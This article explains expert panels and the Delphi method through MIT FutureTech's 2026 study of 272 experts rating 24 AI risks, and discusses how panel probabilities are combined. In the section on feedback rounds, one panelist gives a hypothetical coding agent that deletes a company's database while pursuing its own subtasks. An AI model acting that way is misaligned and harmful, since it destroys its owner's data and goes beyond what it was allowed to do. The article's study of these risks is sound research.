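# Expert panels on AI risks: what agreement thresholds mean and what to conclude when experts are few

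## What is an expert panel on AI risks asked to do?

An expert panel on AI risks is a group of people with relevant knowledge who all answer the same questions about the harm artificial intelligence might do, so that a research team can combine their answers. Governments, companies and researchers use such panels to decide which dangers to deal with first and who should do it. Specialists call the practice expert elicitation, which covers any structured procedure for obtaining expert judgements that others can combine and check. A recent and unusually large example comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 272 experts thought of 24 risks.

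### Why ask experts at all

An insurer doesn't need an expert panel to estimate how often houses burn down, because it can divide last year's fires by the number of houses. Some AI harms allow something similar, since deepfake fraud and privacy violations already happen daily. But there are no past cases to count for a harm such as a million deaths from a weapon designed with AI, and the absence of cases over a few years of fast-changing technology is weak evidence about the next five years. Saeri and colleagues give thin data and rapid change as reasons for turning to experts.

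In *The Delphi Method* (1969), Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank that advised the US Air Force, sorted the material behind a decision by how much evidence supports it. Knowledge has the most support and speculation the least. Between them is a wide range that Dalkey called opinion, where there is some basis for belief but too little to settle the matter. Dalkey complained that analysts tended to calculate what they could and leave the rest to the "wisdom" of whoever read the report, which nobody had standards for judging. A panel at least makes this judgement explicit and attaches numbers to it. Dalkey was less hopeful about speculation, and doubted that a decision-maker gains much from a refined version of it. Some questions about AI remain close to speculation even when a panel follows a careful procedure.

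When usable data exist, statistical methods are usually a better choice than a panel. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend them whenever feasible, because people generally predict worse than a statistical model using the same data.

### Three kinds of question

"How likely is it that AI will cause more than a million deaths by the end of 2030?" asks for a forecast, which can be scored once the date has passed. A single outcome is weak evidence of accuracy, since an event with a 10% chance of happening usually doesn't happen. With many forecasts from the same people, a scorer can compare the stated probabilities with how often the events happened. Until someone does that, a panel's average probability is a summary of what its members believe. Saeri and colleagues give this warning about their own figures.

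A panel may also be asked to appraise evidence, with a question such as "How well supported is the claim that current AI systems give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon?" The experts then judge existing studies by their number, their design and whether they measured the right thing. Later events can't show whether the rating was right, because today's evidence could be poor even if an attack of this kind next year showed the claim to be true. Other readers can instead check the rating against the studies and dispute it.

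The last kind of question is about responsibility, such as "Who should act to prevent this harm, the developer of the model, the firm that deploys it or a regulator?" Saeri and colleagues define responsibility by an actor's capability to address a risk, its obligation to do so and its causal influence on the harm. Capability and causal influence are at least partly matters of fact, but obligation is a value judgement, so later events cannot show whether the experts judged it correctly.

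Dalkey proposed indirect tests for value judgements. The answers should not be scattered at random, they should move closer together when people see one another's views, and two similar groups should reach similar results. These tests measure stability, so two panels from the same profession could pass all of them and still share a blind spot. Dalkey also mentioned some evidence that people stating purely personal values hardly change their answers after seeing the group's.

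Researchers use expert panels to estimate how likely an event is, to predict when it will occur and to identify policy priorities, according to guidance from RAND. One questionnaire often combines these kinds of question, and a well-designed questionnaire asks about each one separately. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) had 29 European experts rate statements about AI policy, such as that the EU will set up citizen panels on AI, once for probability and once for desirability. The experts tended to rate the policies they most wanted, including greater citizen participation, as less likely. A single question about whether citizen panels "have a future" would not have shown whether the experts wanted the panels or expected them.

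### What ten ratings can show

Many panels ask experts to rate something on an ordered scale. Suppose ten experts rate how responsible AI developers are for preventing some harm, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Their answers, sorted, are 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5.

The mean is the sum divided by ten, or 3.5. The median is the middle of the sorted list, here halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, or 4. Neither number shows that the panel is split into a camp of three at the bottom and a camp of seven at the top. Seeing that requires a measure of spread. The standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, is 1.5, which is large for a scale only four steps long. Many panel studies instead report the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers and here runs from 2 to 5.

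On an ordered scale, 5 is more than 4, but the step from 4 to 5 may not be the same size as the step from 1 to 2. In the severity scale that Saeri and colleagues used, "substantial" physical harm meant 1 to 99 casualties and "severe" harm reached up to 1 million deaths. A mean treats such steps as equal. The median uses only the order of the answers, so it is the safer summary, but it doesn't show how far dissenting answers are from the rest.

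### The Delphi method

The best-known way of running a panel is the Delphi method. It comes from a project, later called "Project Delphi", that RAND conceived in 1948 to improve the Air Force's forecasts of how technology would affect warfare. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team wanted a reliable expert consensus to use where there was no empirical evidence. The first panel's seven members estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The estimates moved much closer together, but no event has ever shown whether they became more accurate.

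RAND kept that report secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer then described the procedure publicly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). Experts answer a series of questionnaires, with controlled feedback of opinion between them. Khodyakov and colleagues found that researchers had published 19,831 English-language journal articles on the method by mid-2022, about two thirds of them in medical journals.

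A Delphi study usually goes like this:

1. The organisers settle the questions. In the classical form the panel does part of this work, in an open first round where members list the issues that matter and the organisers turn the list into a questionnaire. Most studies now skip this and start with fixed questions.
2. Each expert answers alone, without knowing what the others think.
3. The organisers return a summary to everyone, typically the median and the quartiles, with no names attached. Many also circulate reasons. In the version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described, experts outside the middle half of the answers had to defend their position or reconsider it.
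4. Each expert revises the answer or leaves it as it was.
5. The rounds continue until a stopping rule applies, and the group's answer is the median or mean of the last round, normally with equal weight for every member.

Rowe and Wright recommend stopping a panel when its answers are stable, which in their reading of the evidence usually means three rounds. They note that stable answers can still be far apart. If experts have settled on different views for good reasons, it would be a mistake to run more rounds to force agreement. The panel would also lose members, since some drop out after each round. Other studies fix the number of rounds beforehand or stop once the panel reaches consensus. Stopping at consensus is the riskiest of these rules because it ends the process when agreement happens to look best.

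A one-off survey stops after the second step. It is cheap and its answers are independent, but an expert who misread a question never finds out, and an expert who knows something the others do not cannot tell them. At the other extreme is a committee that drafts a joint text. Its members can argue freely, but they produce wording that all of them can accept, and a reader can seldom tell from it how many had doubts or how strong the doubts were. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, place Delphi between the two, because members exchange information only through a restricted channel and the result is usually calculated from their answers.

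The organisers of a Policy Delphi recruit a deliberately mixed panel and try to map the disagreements and the assumptions behind them, rather than seek agreement. Ojanen and colleagues used this form and let new experts join in the second round to widen the range of views.

### What anonymity and feedback prevent, and what they can cause

Free discussion has well-documented faults. Dalkey observed that whoever talks the most heavily influences the group, even though how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Bolger and colleagues add groupthink, in which members put harmony ahead of accuracy, and the tendency to discuss what everybody already knows instead of sharing what only one member knows. Anonymity weakens the influence of status and lets people change their minds without losing face. Feedback helps when two experts differ only because they understood a definition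 differently, since they can correct this once they see each other's reasons. Saeri and colleagues call this artificial disagreement, and hoped that several rounds would remove it and leave the real disagreement.

Feedback has a cost, however. An expert who learns that the median is 4 feels some pressure to move towards 4, even if nobody has offered an argument. Suppose the three low raters in the invented panel do so:

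| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 1, 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Median | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Share rating 4 or 5 | 70% | 80% |

The spread has halved without any new information, and a panel that had set 75% as its threshold for consensus would now declare consensus. The median has not moved, because it can only change if a panelist's estimate crosses it.

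RAND's experiments suggest that this worry is realistic. Dalkey compared how far people shifted their estimates with how far those estimates had been from the group's median and from the correct answer. Both distances had an effect, but the "pull of the median" was much stronger. The same spread of answers also went with a larger error in the second round than in the first. Agreement that people reach independently is therefore better evidence of accuracy than agreement that appears after feedback, and readers can't tell which kind they are seeing if a study publishes only its final round.

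### Does Delphi make the answers more accurate?

In Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Delphi panels did better than the plain average of independent answers in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. The review found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, such as letting people talk between two rounds of private estimates.

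The tally of twelve to two overstates the support for Delphi. By Rowe and Wright's account, accuracy rose significantly over the rounds in only five of the twelve studies, and two of those five may rest on the same data. The other seven gave qualified support: Delphi did better more often than not, or only for some tasks or some panels. A plain average, such as the median, is also a strong competitor. Whatever the true value, the median of a group is at least as close to it as half of the members are. If the truth lies above the median, everyone at or below the median is at least as far off, and the same holds the other way round. Dalkey called this a near-tautology. Feedback is therefore useful only if it adds to the accuracy gained by taking the median.

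Dalkey's experiments suggest how large the extra gain is. Students, most of them from the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated quantities such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965, saw the group's median and quartiles, and estimated again. The group's median improved on 89 of the 220 questions, got worse on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so 64% of the changes were improvements. In a separate comparison, questionnaire groups were more accurate than face-to-face groups on 13 of 20 questions, but that result is not statistically significant by itself.

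Dalkey proposed an explanation for why seeing the group's median can improve a panel's answers even when its members learn nothing else. People who kept their first-round answers were, on average, closer to the truth than those who later changed theirs. When the others moved towards the group's average, that average shifted towards the holdouts, and so towards the truth. Dalkey found that this accounts for only part of the improvement. It also depends on the holdouts knowing more, which is plausible for almanac questions but much less certain on AI risk, where people may hold firm out of conviction.

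Experiments conflict on whether feedback improves people's answers or they simply do better when they think twice. In one of Dalkey's tests, a group that answered again without feedback improved on nine questions and got worse on nine, while a group with feedback improved on eight and got worse on five. Rowe and Wright discuss later studies in which feedback was unnecessary or even harmful compared with a control group that only answered again. They suspect the reason is that the experimenters mostly gave people only averages as feedback.

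Their own 1996 experiment supports them. Some participants saw only statistics, some saw only other people's reasons, and some saw nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less readily, but when they did, they tended to move in the right direction, and their accuracy improved the most. Dalkey had earlier found no gain from circulating reasons. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, since Dalkey's students could offer one another little more than guesses about how to estimate the answers. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) report in *The Delphi Method, IV* that accuracy rose significantly when the organisers supplied a relevant fact along with the usual statistics. This evidence suggests that a panel gains most from a second round when someone contributes relevant information.

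Nearly all of this work used students, and often trivia questions. One exception in Rowe and Wright's review compared panels of computing staff and naval personnel on questions inside and outside their own fields. Over the rounds, accuracy rose on questions in the panel's field and fell on the others. This is mildly encouraging for panels of specialists, but less so for a panel whose members each rate two dozen AI risks, most of which will be outside any one member's speciality. Rowe and Wright also cite evidence that experts are more useful for assessing the present than for predicting change, which would favour asking them to appraise evidence rather than make five-year forecasts.

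More recent tests have mostly examined which parts of the Delphi method matter. Belton, Wright and colleagues (2021), in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, found no sign that participants became overloaded or lost interest when groups of up to 19 exchanged written reasons. Bolger and colleagues varied group size and diversity of opinion in a forecasting experiment. People in small and large groups were more likely to revise their forecasts than people in medium-sized ones, but group size had no effect on how much the forecasts improved. The number of experts who changed their minds between rounds therefore doesn't show whether a panel learned anything, though Delphi reports sometimes cite it as a sign that the process worked.

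## How was the largest panel on AI risks run, and what did it find?

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study online, in three rounds between September and November 2025. The panel judged 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. An earlier MIT project had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists into these 24 kinds. In the study's best-known result, the experts, on average, gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. How alarming that is depends on who answered, and even more on what the questionnaire counted as a catastrophe.

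### Who answered

Saeri and colleagues recruited experts in four ways: they emailed people from a database built from conference lists, publications and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, opened a public application form, and approached others through professional networks. They could track responses only for the direct emails and nominations. Of the 826 people invited in those two ways, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Up to 109 of the 272 experts therefore came through the public form or the networks, where the response rate is unknown. People who worry about AI have more reason to volunteer for a survey about its dangers, and the team accepts that its panel may be more concerned than experts in general.

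Candidates needed either at least two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory, government agency or think tank, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Screening questions at the start of the survey excluded anyone who met neither condition. Of the 272 participants, 269 had the job experience and 228 met both conditions. These rules select people who work on AI risk, so an epidemiologist who knows a great deal about how pandemics spread, or an engineer who knows a great deal about how power grids fail, would not have qualified if they had never worked on AI.

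The panel covered 37 countries unevenly. Of the 211 experts whose region the team reports, 91 were in North America and 76 in Europe, together 79%. Another 17 were in Asia, 3 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 2 in Africa. About two thirds of those who named an employer worked at universities or other research organisations, and twelve worked for governments. Nine worked for frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, so very few panelists can have seen those companies' unreleased systems first-hand.

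### How the rounds worked

In September the experts gave their first ratings and could add written reasons. In October they saw histograms of everyone's answers, along with the anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. The team repeated this in November. It also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged. 214 experts (79%) finished all three rounds.

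Panelists received arguments as well as averages as feedback, the kind Rowe and Wright found most useful. In the third round, they could read a dozen comments on misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals or values, along with an AI-written summary of the comments. According to the summary, some experts thought that AI has no real goals. One panelist objected that if a coding agent deletes a company's database while working through its own list of subtasks, it is pursuing a goal that conflicts with its owner's, whatever one calls it. Experts who read such exchanges can at least see when they disagree about the meaning of a word, such as "goal".

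Experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, except when asked about their top concerns. This restriction addresses a problem in the older Delphi experiments, where panels became less accurate over the rounds on questions outside their field. The average panelist claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks. Environmental harm had the fewest raters, at 34, and lack of transparency had the most, at 163.

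Self-selection can also bias the ratings, however. People often specialise in a danger because they think it is serious, so the experts who rated each risk may have been those most worried about it. Self-selection also means that a partly different group rated each risk. If weapons rank above discrimination, the reason could be that weapons are the greater danger, or that people who study weapons are more pessimistic than people who study discrimination.

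### What the experts were asked about severity

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce these risks.

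The scale described each level for ten kinds of harm. Three of them are enough to show how it worked:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
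| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy |

According to the definitions that MIT FutureTech published with the data, when a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. A risk that kills nobody therefore counts as catastrophic if it costs enough money.

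The team calculated two main numbers from the answers. One is the average share of points that experts put on the catastrophic level. The other is a severity score, which is the average of the five levels, numbered from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and weighted by their probabilities. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with 20% on negligible, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic. Its score is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

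As with any mean of ordered ratings, very different risks can get the same score. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm scores 3, and so does a risk with a 50% chance of doing nothing and a 50% chance of killing more than a million people.

### The severity results

The five risks with the highest severity scores were, in order, dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and false information. "Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems acquiring skills that could cause mass harm, such as deception, hacking or weapons design. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result. The last three risks scored 3.49, 3.47 and 3.44, so their order means very little.

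The probabilities of catastrophe differ more. For some of the risks that the experts rated most dangerous, the averages were:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | about 17% | 7% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

The experts gave misalignment a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, higher than false information's, yet false information is in the top five by severity score and misalignment isn't. They must have put more of their remaining points on the milder levels for misalignment than they did for false information.

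The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, for power centralisation from 12.1% to 24.8% and for false information from 8.9% to 18.1%. The team calculated these by bootstrapping, which means drawing many imaginary panels at random from the real answers and working out the average for each. The intervals show how much the result depends on which experts took part, but not how far the average may be from the truth. If all the experts made the same mistake, the interval could still be very narrow. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so a second panel recruited in the same way might have changed the headline count to 17 or 19 risks over the 10% line.

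We can also roughly estimate how much the experts differed from the width of an interval. A 95% interval is about four standard errors wide, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters. For weapons and cyberattacks, which 84 experts claimed as a speciality, this gives a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points, or 26 if only four fifths of them answered in the last round. Since nobody can answer less than zero, such a large spread around an average of 21% means that many experts gave much lower figures and a minority gave very high ones. Saeri and colleagues confirm that disagreement was greatest about the catastrophic level. They applied no consensus threshold to the severity answers.

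The experts gave an average probability of catastrophe of about 20%. The average would have been the same if every expert had answered 20% or if a fifth had answered 100% and the rest zero. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) wrongly reports this average as one in five scientists thinking that AI could develop dangerous capabilities.

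### What difference mitigation makes

Under pragmatic mitigations, every risk's severity score fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Five risks stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The chance of catastrophe did not fall below 5% for any risk.

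The falls were largest for risks that started high, and Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, they may think work on them has already begun, or the figures may have had further to fall. The study's results don't show which of these reasons apply. One panelist wondered how much of the difference between the scenarios came from people's habit of subtracting a round number, such as 5 or 10 points.

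The experts may also have had different policies in mind, because the team described the mitigations in only one sentence. It did so on purpose, fearing that a figure such as a share of GDP would pull answers towards it. One expert objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that nobody in nuclear safety would economise on protection. Outcomes in 2030 will not cleanly test either set of answers, because companies and governments will probably do more than nothing, and what they do may not match what any particular expert imagined.

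The team did not ask the experts which measures would work or what they would cost. The project's public page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, nonetheless says the experts pointed to stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. Some panelists argued for such measures in their comments, but the findings about them are the research team's own inferences.

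### Who would be harmed

Experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups and 14 economic sectors are to each risk. They judged AI users and affected members of the public to be the most vulnerable groups, with median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. They rated the companies that supply computing power and data at 2 for most risks. They judged information, national security and finance to be the most vulnerable sectors. They assigned most of the responsibility for prevention to AI developers and governance bodies.

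Some of the sector ratings depend on how the team drew the categories. "Accommodation, food and other services" was rated among the less vulnerable sectors, but it also included religious and civil society organisations, so the low rating covers humanitarian groups that readers would not expect from the name. One panelist pointed out that hackers who broke into the International Committee of the Red Cross's systems in 2022 reached the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

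### What worried the experts most

The team asked everyone, whatever their speciality, to pick up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most over the next five years. No risk came near a majority:

| Risk | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

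If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been picked by about 12.5% of people, and even the most popular choice received only about twice that share. The list of concerns also differs from the severity ranking. Disinformation campaigns and the loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer agree on basic facts, are not among the five most severe risks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth by severity.

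Saeri and colleagues suggest that some dangers seem more vivid to people who don't work on them, or that experts care about things the severity scale leaves out. The panelists' comments support the second explanation. One panelist chose the loss of human agency because few people would work on it in the next five years, even though that might be the only period in which anyone could prevent the worst outcomes. That is a good reason for concern, but it has little to do with how much harm will occur by 2030. The top-concerns question may be more relevant than the severity ratings to someone deciding where to put money or staff, but the answers don't support the idea that AI experts agree on what to fear most.

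### What counts as a catastrophe

The catastrophic level includes outcomes as different as more than a million deaths, human extinction, a worldwide loss of privacy and a financial loss of 100 billion dollars. Dividing the financial threshold by the death threshold gives 100,000 dollars per life. A loss of 100 billion dollars is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of harm at each level may not be equivalent, and say that fixing this would take a separate Delphi study of the scale.

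The questionnaire did not ask which kind of harm experts expected, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about deaths. Comments on other risks suggest that experts sometimes based their answers on financial losses. One panelist calculated that a million software engineers earning 100,000 dollars a year losing their jobs for one year would count as catastrophic on the scale, even if society as a whole was flourishing. Another comment puts the catastrophic threshold for scams at 20 billion dollars a year, apparently by dividing 100 billion by the five years of the forecast, and concludes that AI-assisted scams have already passed it. An expert who reasons this way should put nearly all 100 points on "catastrophic" even if they expect no deaths.

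News coverage tended to omit that deaths were only one of several outcomes that counted as a catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that might cost millions of lives. The study does not support that figure for deaths. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) included the other outcomes, giving at least a 10% chance of a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

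The same ambiguity weakens a comparison with other industries. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, argues that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks of this size as intolerable. That is surely right for a 10% chance of a million deaths within five years, but much less obvious for a 10% chance that a technology used across the economy causes 100 billion dollars in losses, particularly if nobody subtracts the benefits.

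The scale also has a gap between severe financial losses, which end at 10 billion dollars, and catastrophic ones, which begin at 100 billion, so an expert who expects a loss of 50 billion has no level to choose. The catastrophic level originally began at 10 billion, but the team raised it during a pilot test with six experts because yearly damage from some risks, such as cybercrime, already exceeded that. They decided that adding a sixth level would make the survey too demanding. At least one panelist noticed the gap and asked which level to use. Some experts probably rounded such losses up and others down, which matters most for fraud, cyberattacks and unemployment, where losses in the tens of billions are easy to imagine.

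### Harm from AI, or harm in general?

The pilot test raises another difficulty, because if cybercrime already costs more than 10 billion dollars a year, most of it may have little to do with AI. An expert estimating future harm from "AI-enabled cyberattacks" has to decide how much of it would have happened without AI, and the questionnaire didn't include instructions for this. One panelist asked whether the team wanted the total harm or only the difference from a world without AI. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function that works badly for some patients and keeps them from getting transplants. If the alternative is a blood test those patients can't afford, it isn't clear how many of their deaths the formula caused.

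Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, where a reader, Vasco Grilo, raised the same problem. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered these harms from all causes instead of AI alone. If the answer is "not much", AI may not have increased the risks at all. Experts may just associate it with every risk because it is becoming part of everything.

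The study has no data that could answer Grilo's objection, because neither of its scenarios describes the same five years without AI. The objection hardly applies to some risks, such as misaligned AI systems, which can't exist without AI. It is serious for inequality, environmental harm and disinformation, which have many older causes. One panelist ranked environmental harm as a top concern while saying that it was already severe without AI. A second group of experts could have rated the same harms with the word "AI" removed. If their figures had been close to the panel's, readers could infer little about AI from the published probabilities.

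### Can the 18 risks be added up?

A reader who sees 18 risks, each with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, may conclude that some catastrophe is almost certain. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9^18, or about 15%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%.

Saeri and colleagues reject this reading because they didn't ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe would happen, and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated. MIT Sloan adds that the categories overlap and that the figures should not be combined into one.

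A single event could make four of the 24 forecasts come true. Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI model to make a pathogen that kills two million people. This would count as weapons development and as dangerous capabilities, whose definition includes helping people acquire weapons. If the developer released the model early to beat a rival, the event would also count as competitive dynamics, and if no regulator had required tests, as governance failure. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

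The panelists treated such indirect causes differently. One put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40% because it leads to other harms, including races between developers and unsafe releases. Another gave lack of transparency only a small chance of doing harm, reasoning that its bad effects should be counted under the risks it leads to. Both approaches are sensible, but an average of the resulting estimates is hard to interpret.

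Anyone who accepts the panel's averages should put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 21.5% or more, because it can't be lower than the chance of the most likely single catastrophe, the one from dangerous capabilities. It would be exactly 21.5% if every other catastrophe could happen only as part of that one. There is no useful upper limit, because the individual probabilities add up to far more than 100%. The panel's answers are therefore consistent with a total of 25% or 85%, and only a direct question could have narrowed the range.

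### Why AI welfare is missing from the charts

The team left one of the 24 risks, "AI welfare and rights", out of the main figures because it fit the questionnaire so badly. This risk concerns how people should treat AI systems that might be able to have experiences. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, all to people, property, institutions or the environment, so it had no level for the suffering of an AI system. The list of groups that could be vulnerable also contained only people and organisations.

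The 48 experts who claimed expertise in AI welfare handled this differently. One was more than 99.999% sure that the risk amounts to nothing, but added that if AI systems can suffer, developers might suddenly cause far more suffering than all factory farming has. Another thought current systems very probably have no welfare and worried more that people would make harmful decisions because they wrongly believe otherwise. These experts were rating different things, harm to machines and harm to humans, so more rounds of feedback could not have produced a meaningful average.

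The scale had no place to record harm to AI systems themselves, so Saeri and colleagues warn that low AI welfare ratings, which they published in a supplement, don't mean that experts consider the subject unimportant. They add that the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason. AI welfare is still one of the 24 risks that the team reports as having at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations.

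## How are many experts' probabilities turned into one number?

A panel of ten experts produces ten probabilities, but news stories usually report a single number. The formula used to combine the probabilities can make that number several times larger or smaller, especially when most of the experts' answers are close to zero, as they often are for questions about catastrophes.

### Four rules and one example

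Suppose nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and a tenth puts it at 50%. The arithmetic mean is then:

(9 × 1% + 1 × 50%) / 10 = 5.9%

The mean is 5.9%, but nobody on the panel gave a probability near that, and the tenth expert's answer accounts for 5 of the 5.9 points. The median is 1%, and it would still be 1% if that expert had said 2% or 100%.

A trimmed mean drops the k lowest and k highest of n answers and averages the remaining n − 2k. With k = 1, it drops the 50% answer and one of the 1% answers, and the average of the rest is 1%.

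The geometric mean of odds takes more explaining. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and 50% means odds of 1 to 1. The rule multiplies everyone's odds, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and then p = O / (1 + O)

Here O is the tenth root of (1/99)⁹ × 1, which is 0.0160, so p is about 1.6%. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves doesn't work. For this panel, it would give a 1.5% chance of catastrophe and a 92.5% chance of no catastrophe, which add up to 94% instead of 100%.

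Now let a second expert move from 1% to 50%:

| Rule | Nine say 1%, one says 50% | Eight say 1%, two say 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.9% | 10.8% |
| Median | 1% | 1% |
| Trimmed mean (k = 1) | 1% | 7.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.5% |

### How a mean passes 10% when most experts are below it

In the second panel the mean is above 10%, although eight of the ten experts think the chance is 1%.

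This happens easily with small probabilities because answers can't go below zero. If the typical answer is 1%, an expert can go at most one percentage point lower but up to 99 points higher. Forecasts of dates are lopsided in the same way. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), asked experts for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of reaching human level. The median was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because experts couldn't name a year in the past but could name years up to 5000.

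The gap also appears in surveys about catastrophe. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across the 1,321 answers. Both "AI researchers see a 16% chance of disaster" and "most AI researchers put the chance of disaster at 5% or less" fairly describe this survey, but they would give readers very different impressions.

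The MIT study's best-known result, that 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, is based entirely on panel means, so it doesn't show that most experts gave any of those risks 10% or more. Saeri and colleagues say that they used 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks, and that small changes to the severity scale's wording could move a risk across it. A count of how many experts gave each risk 10% or more would be much easier to interpret, and others could make this count from the team's published data.

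However, there was a practical reason for using means. Each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, and the means for the five levels still add up to 100, while the medians may not. For example, if three experts each put all their points on a different level, the median for every level is zero.

### When the mean is the right rule

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the probability is the arithmetic mean, half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, which is too low for someone in this position.

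The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if every expert has some evidence and a very low answer reflects real knowledge. Suppose one expert answers 20% for lack of information, while a specialist has good grounds for answering one in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 10%. If the specialist got even better evidence and lowered their answer to one in 100,000, the arithmetic mean would still be about 10%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.6% to 0.16%.

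This sensitivity causes trouble when experts give low answers carelessly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Their arithmetic mean is about 50% whatever "effectively zero" means. Their geometric mean of odds is 9% if it means one in 10,000 and 1% if it means one in a million, and few people can tell by introspection which of those they believe. If anyone answers exactly zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others think. On a questionnaire with 100 points to distribute, someone who thinks the chance is one in 1,000 may well enter zero.

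Yampolskiy and LeCun seem to have different theories of what AI is, rather than slightly different readings of the same evidence, which is a reason to use the mean. But the same survey found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. They may have lacked relevant knowledge, in which case their low answers deserve less weight, or people may study AI safety because they are already worried. We can't tell which from the answers alone.

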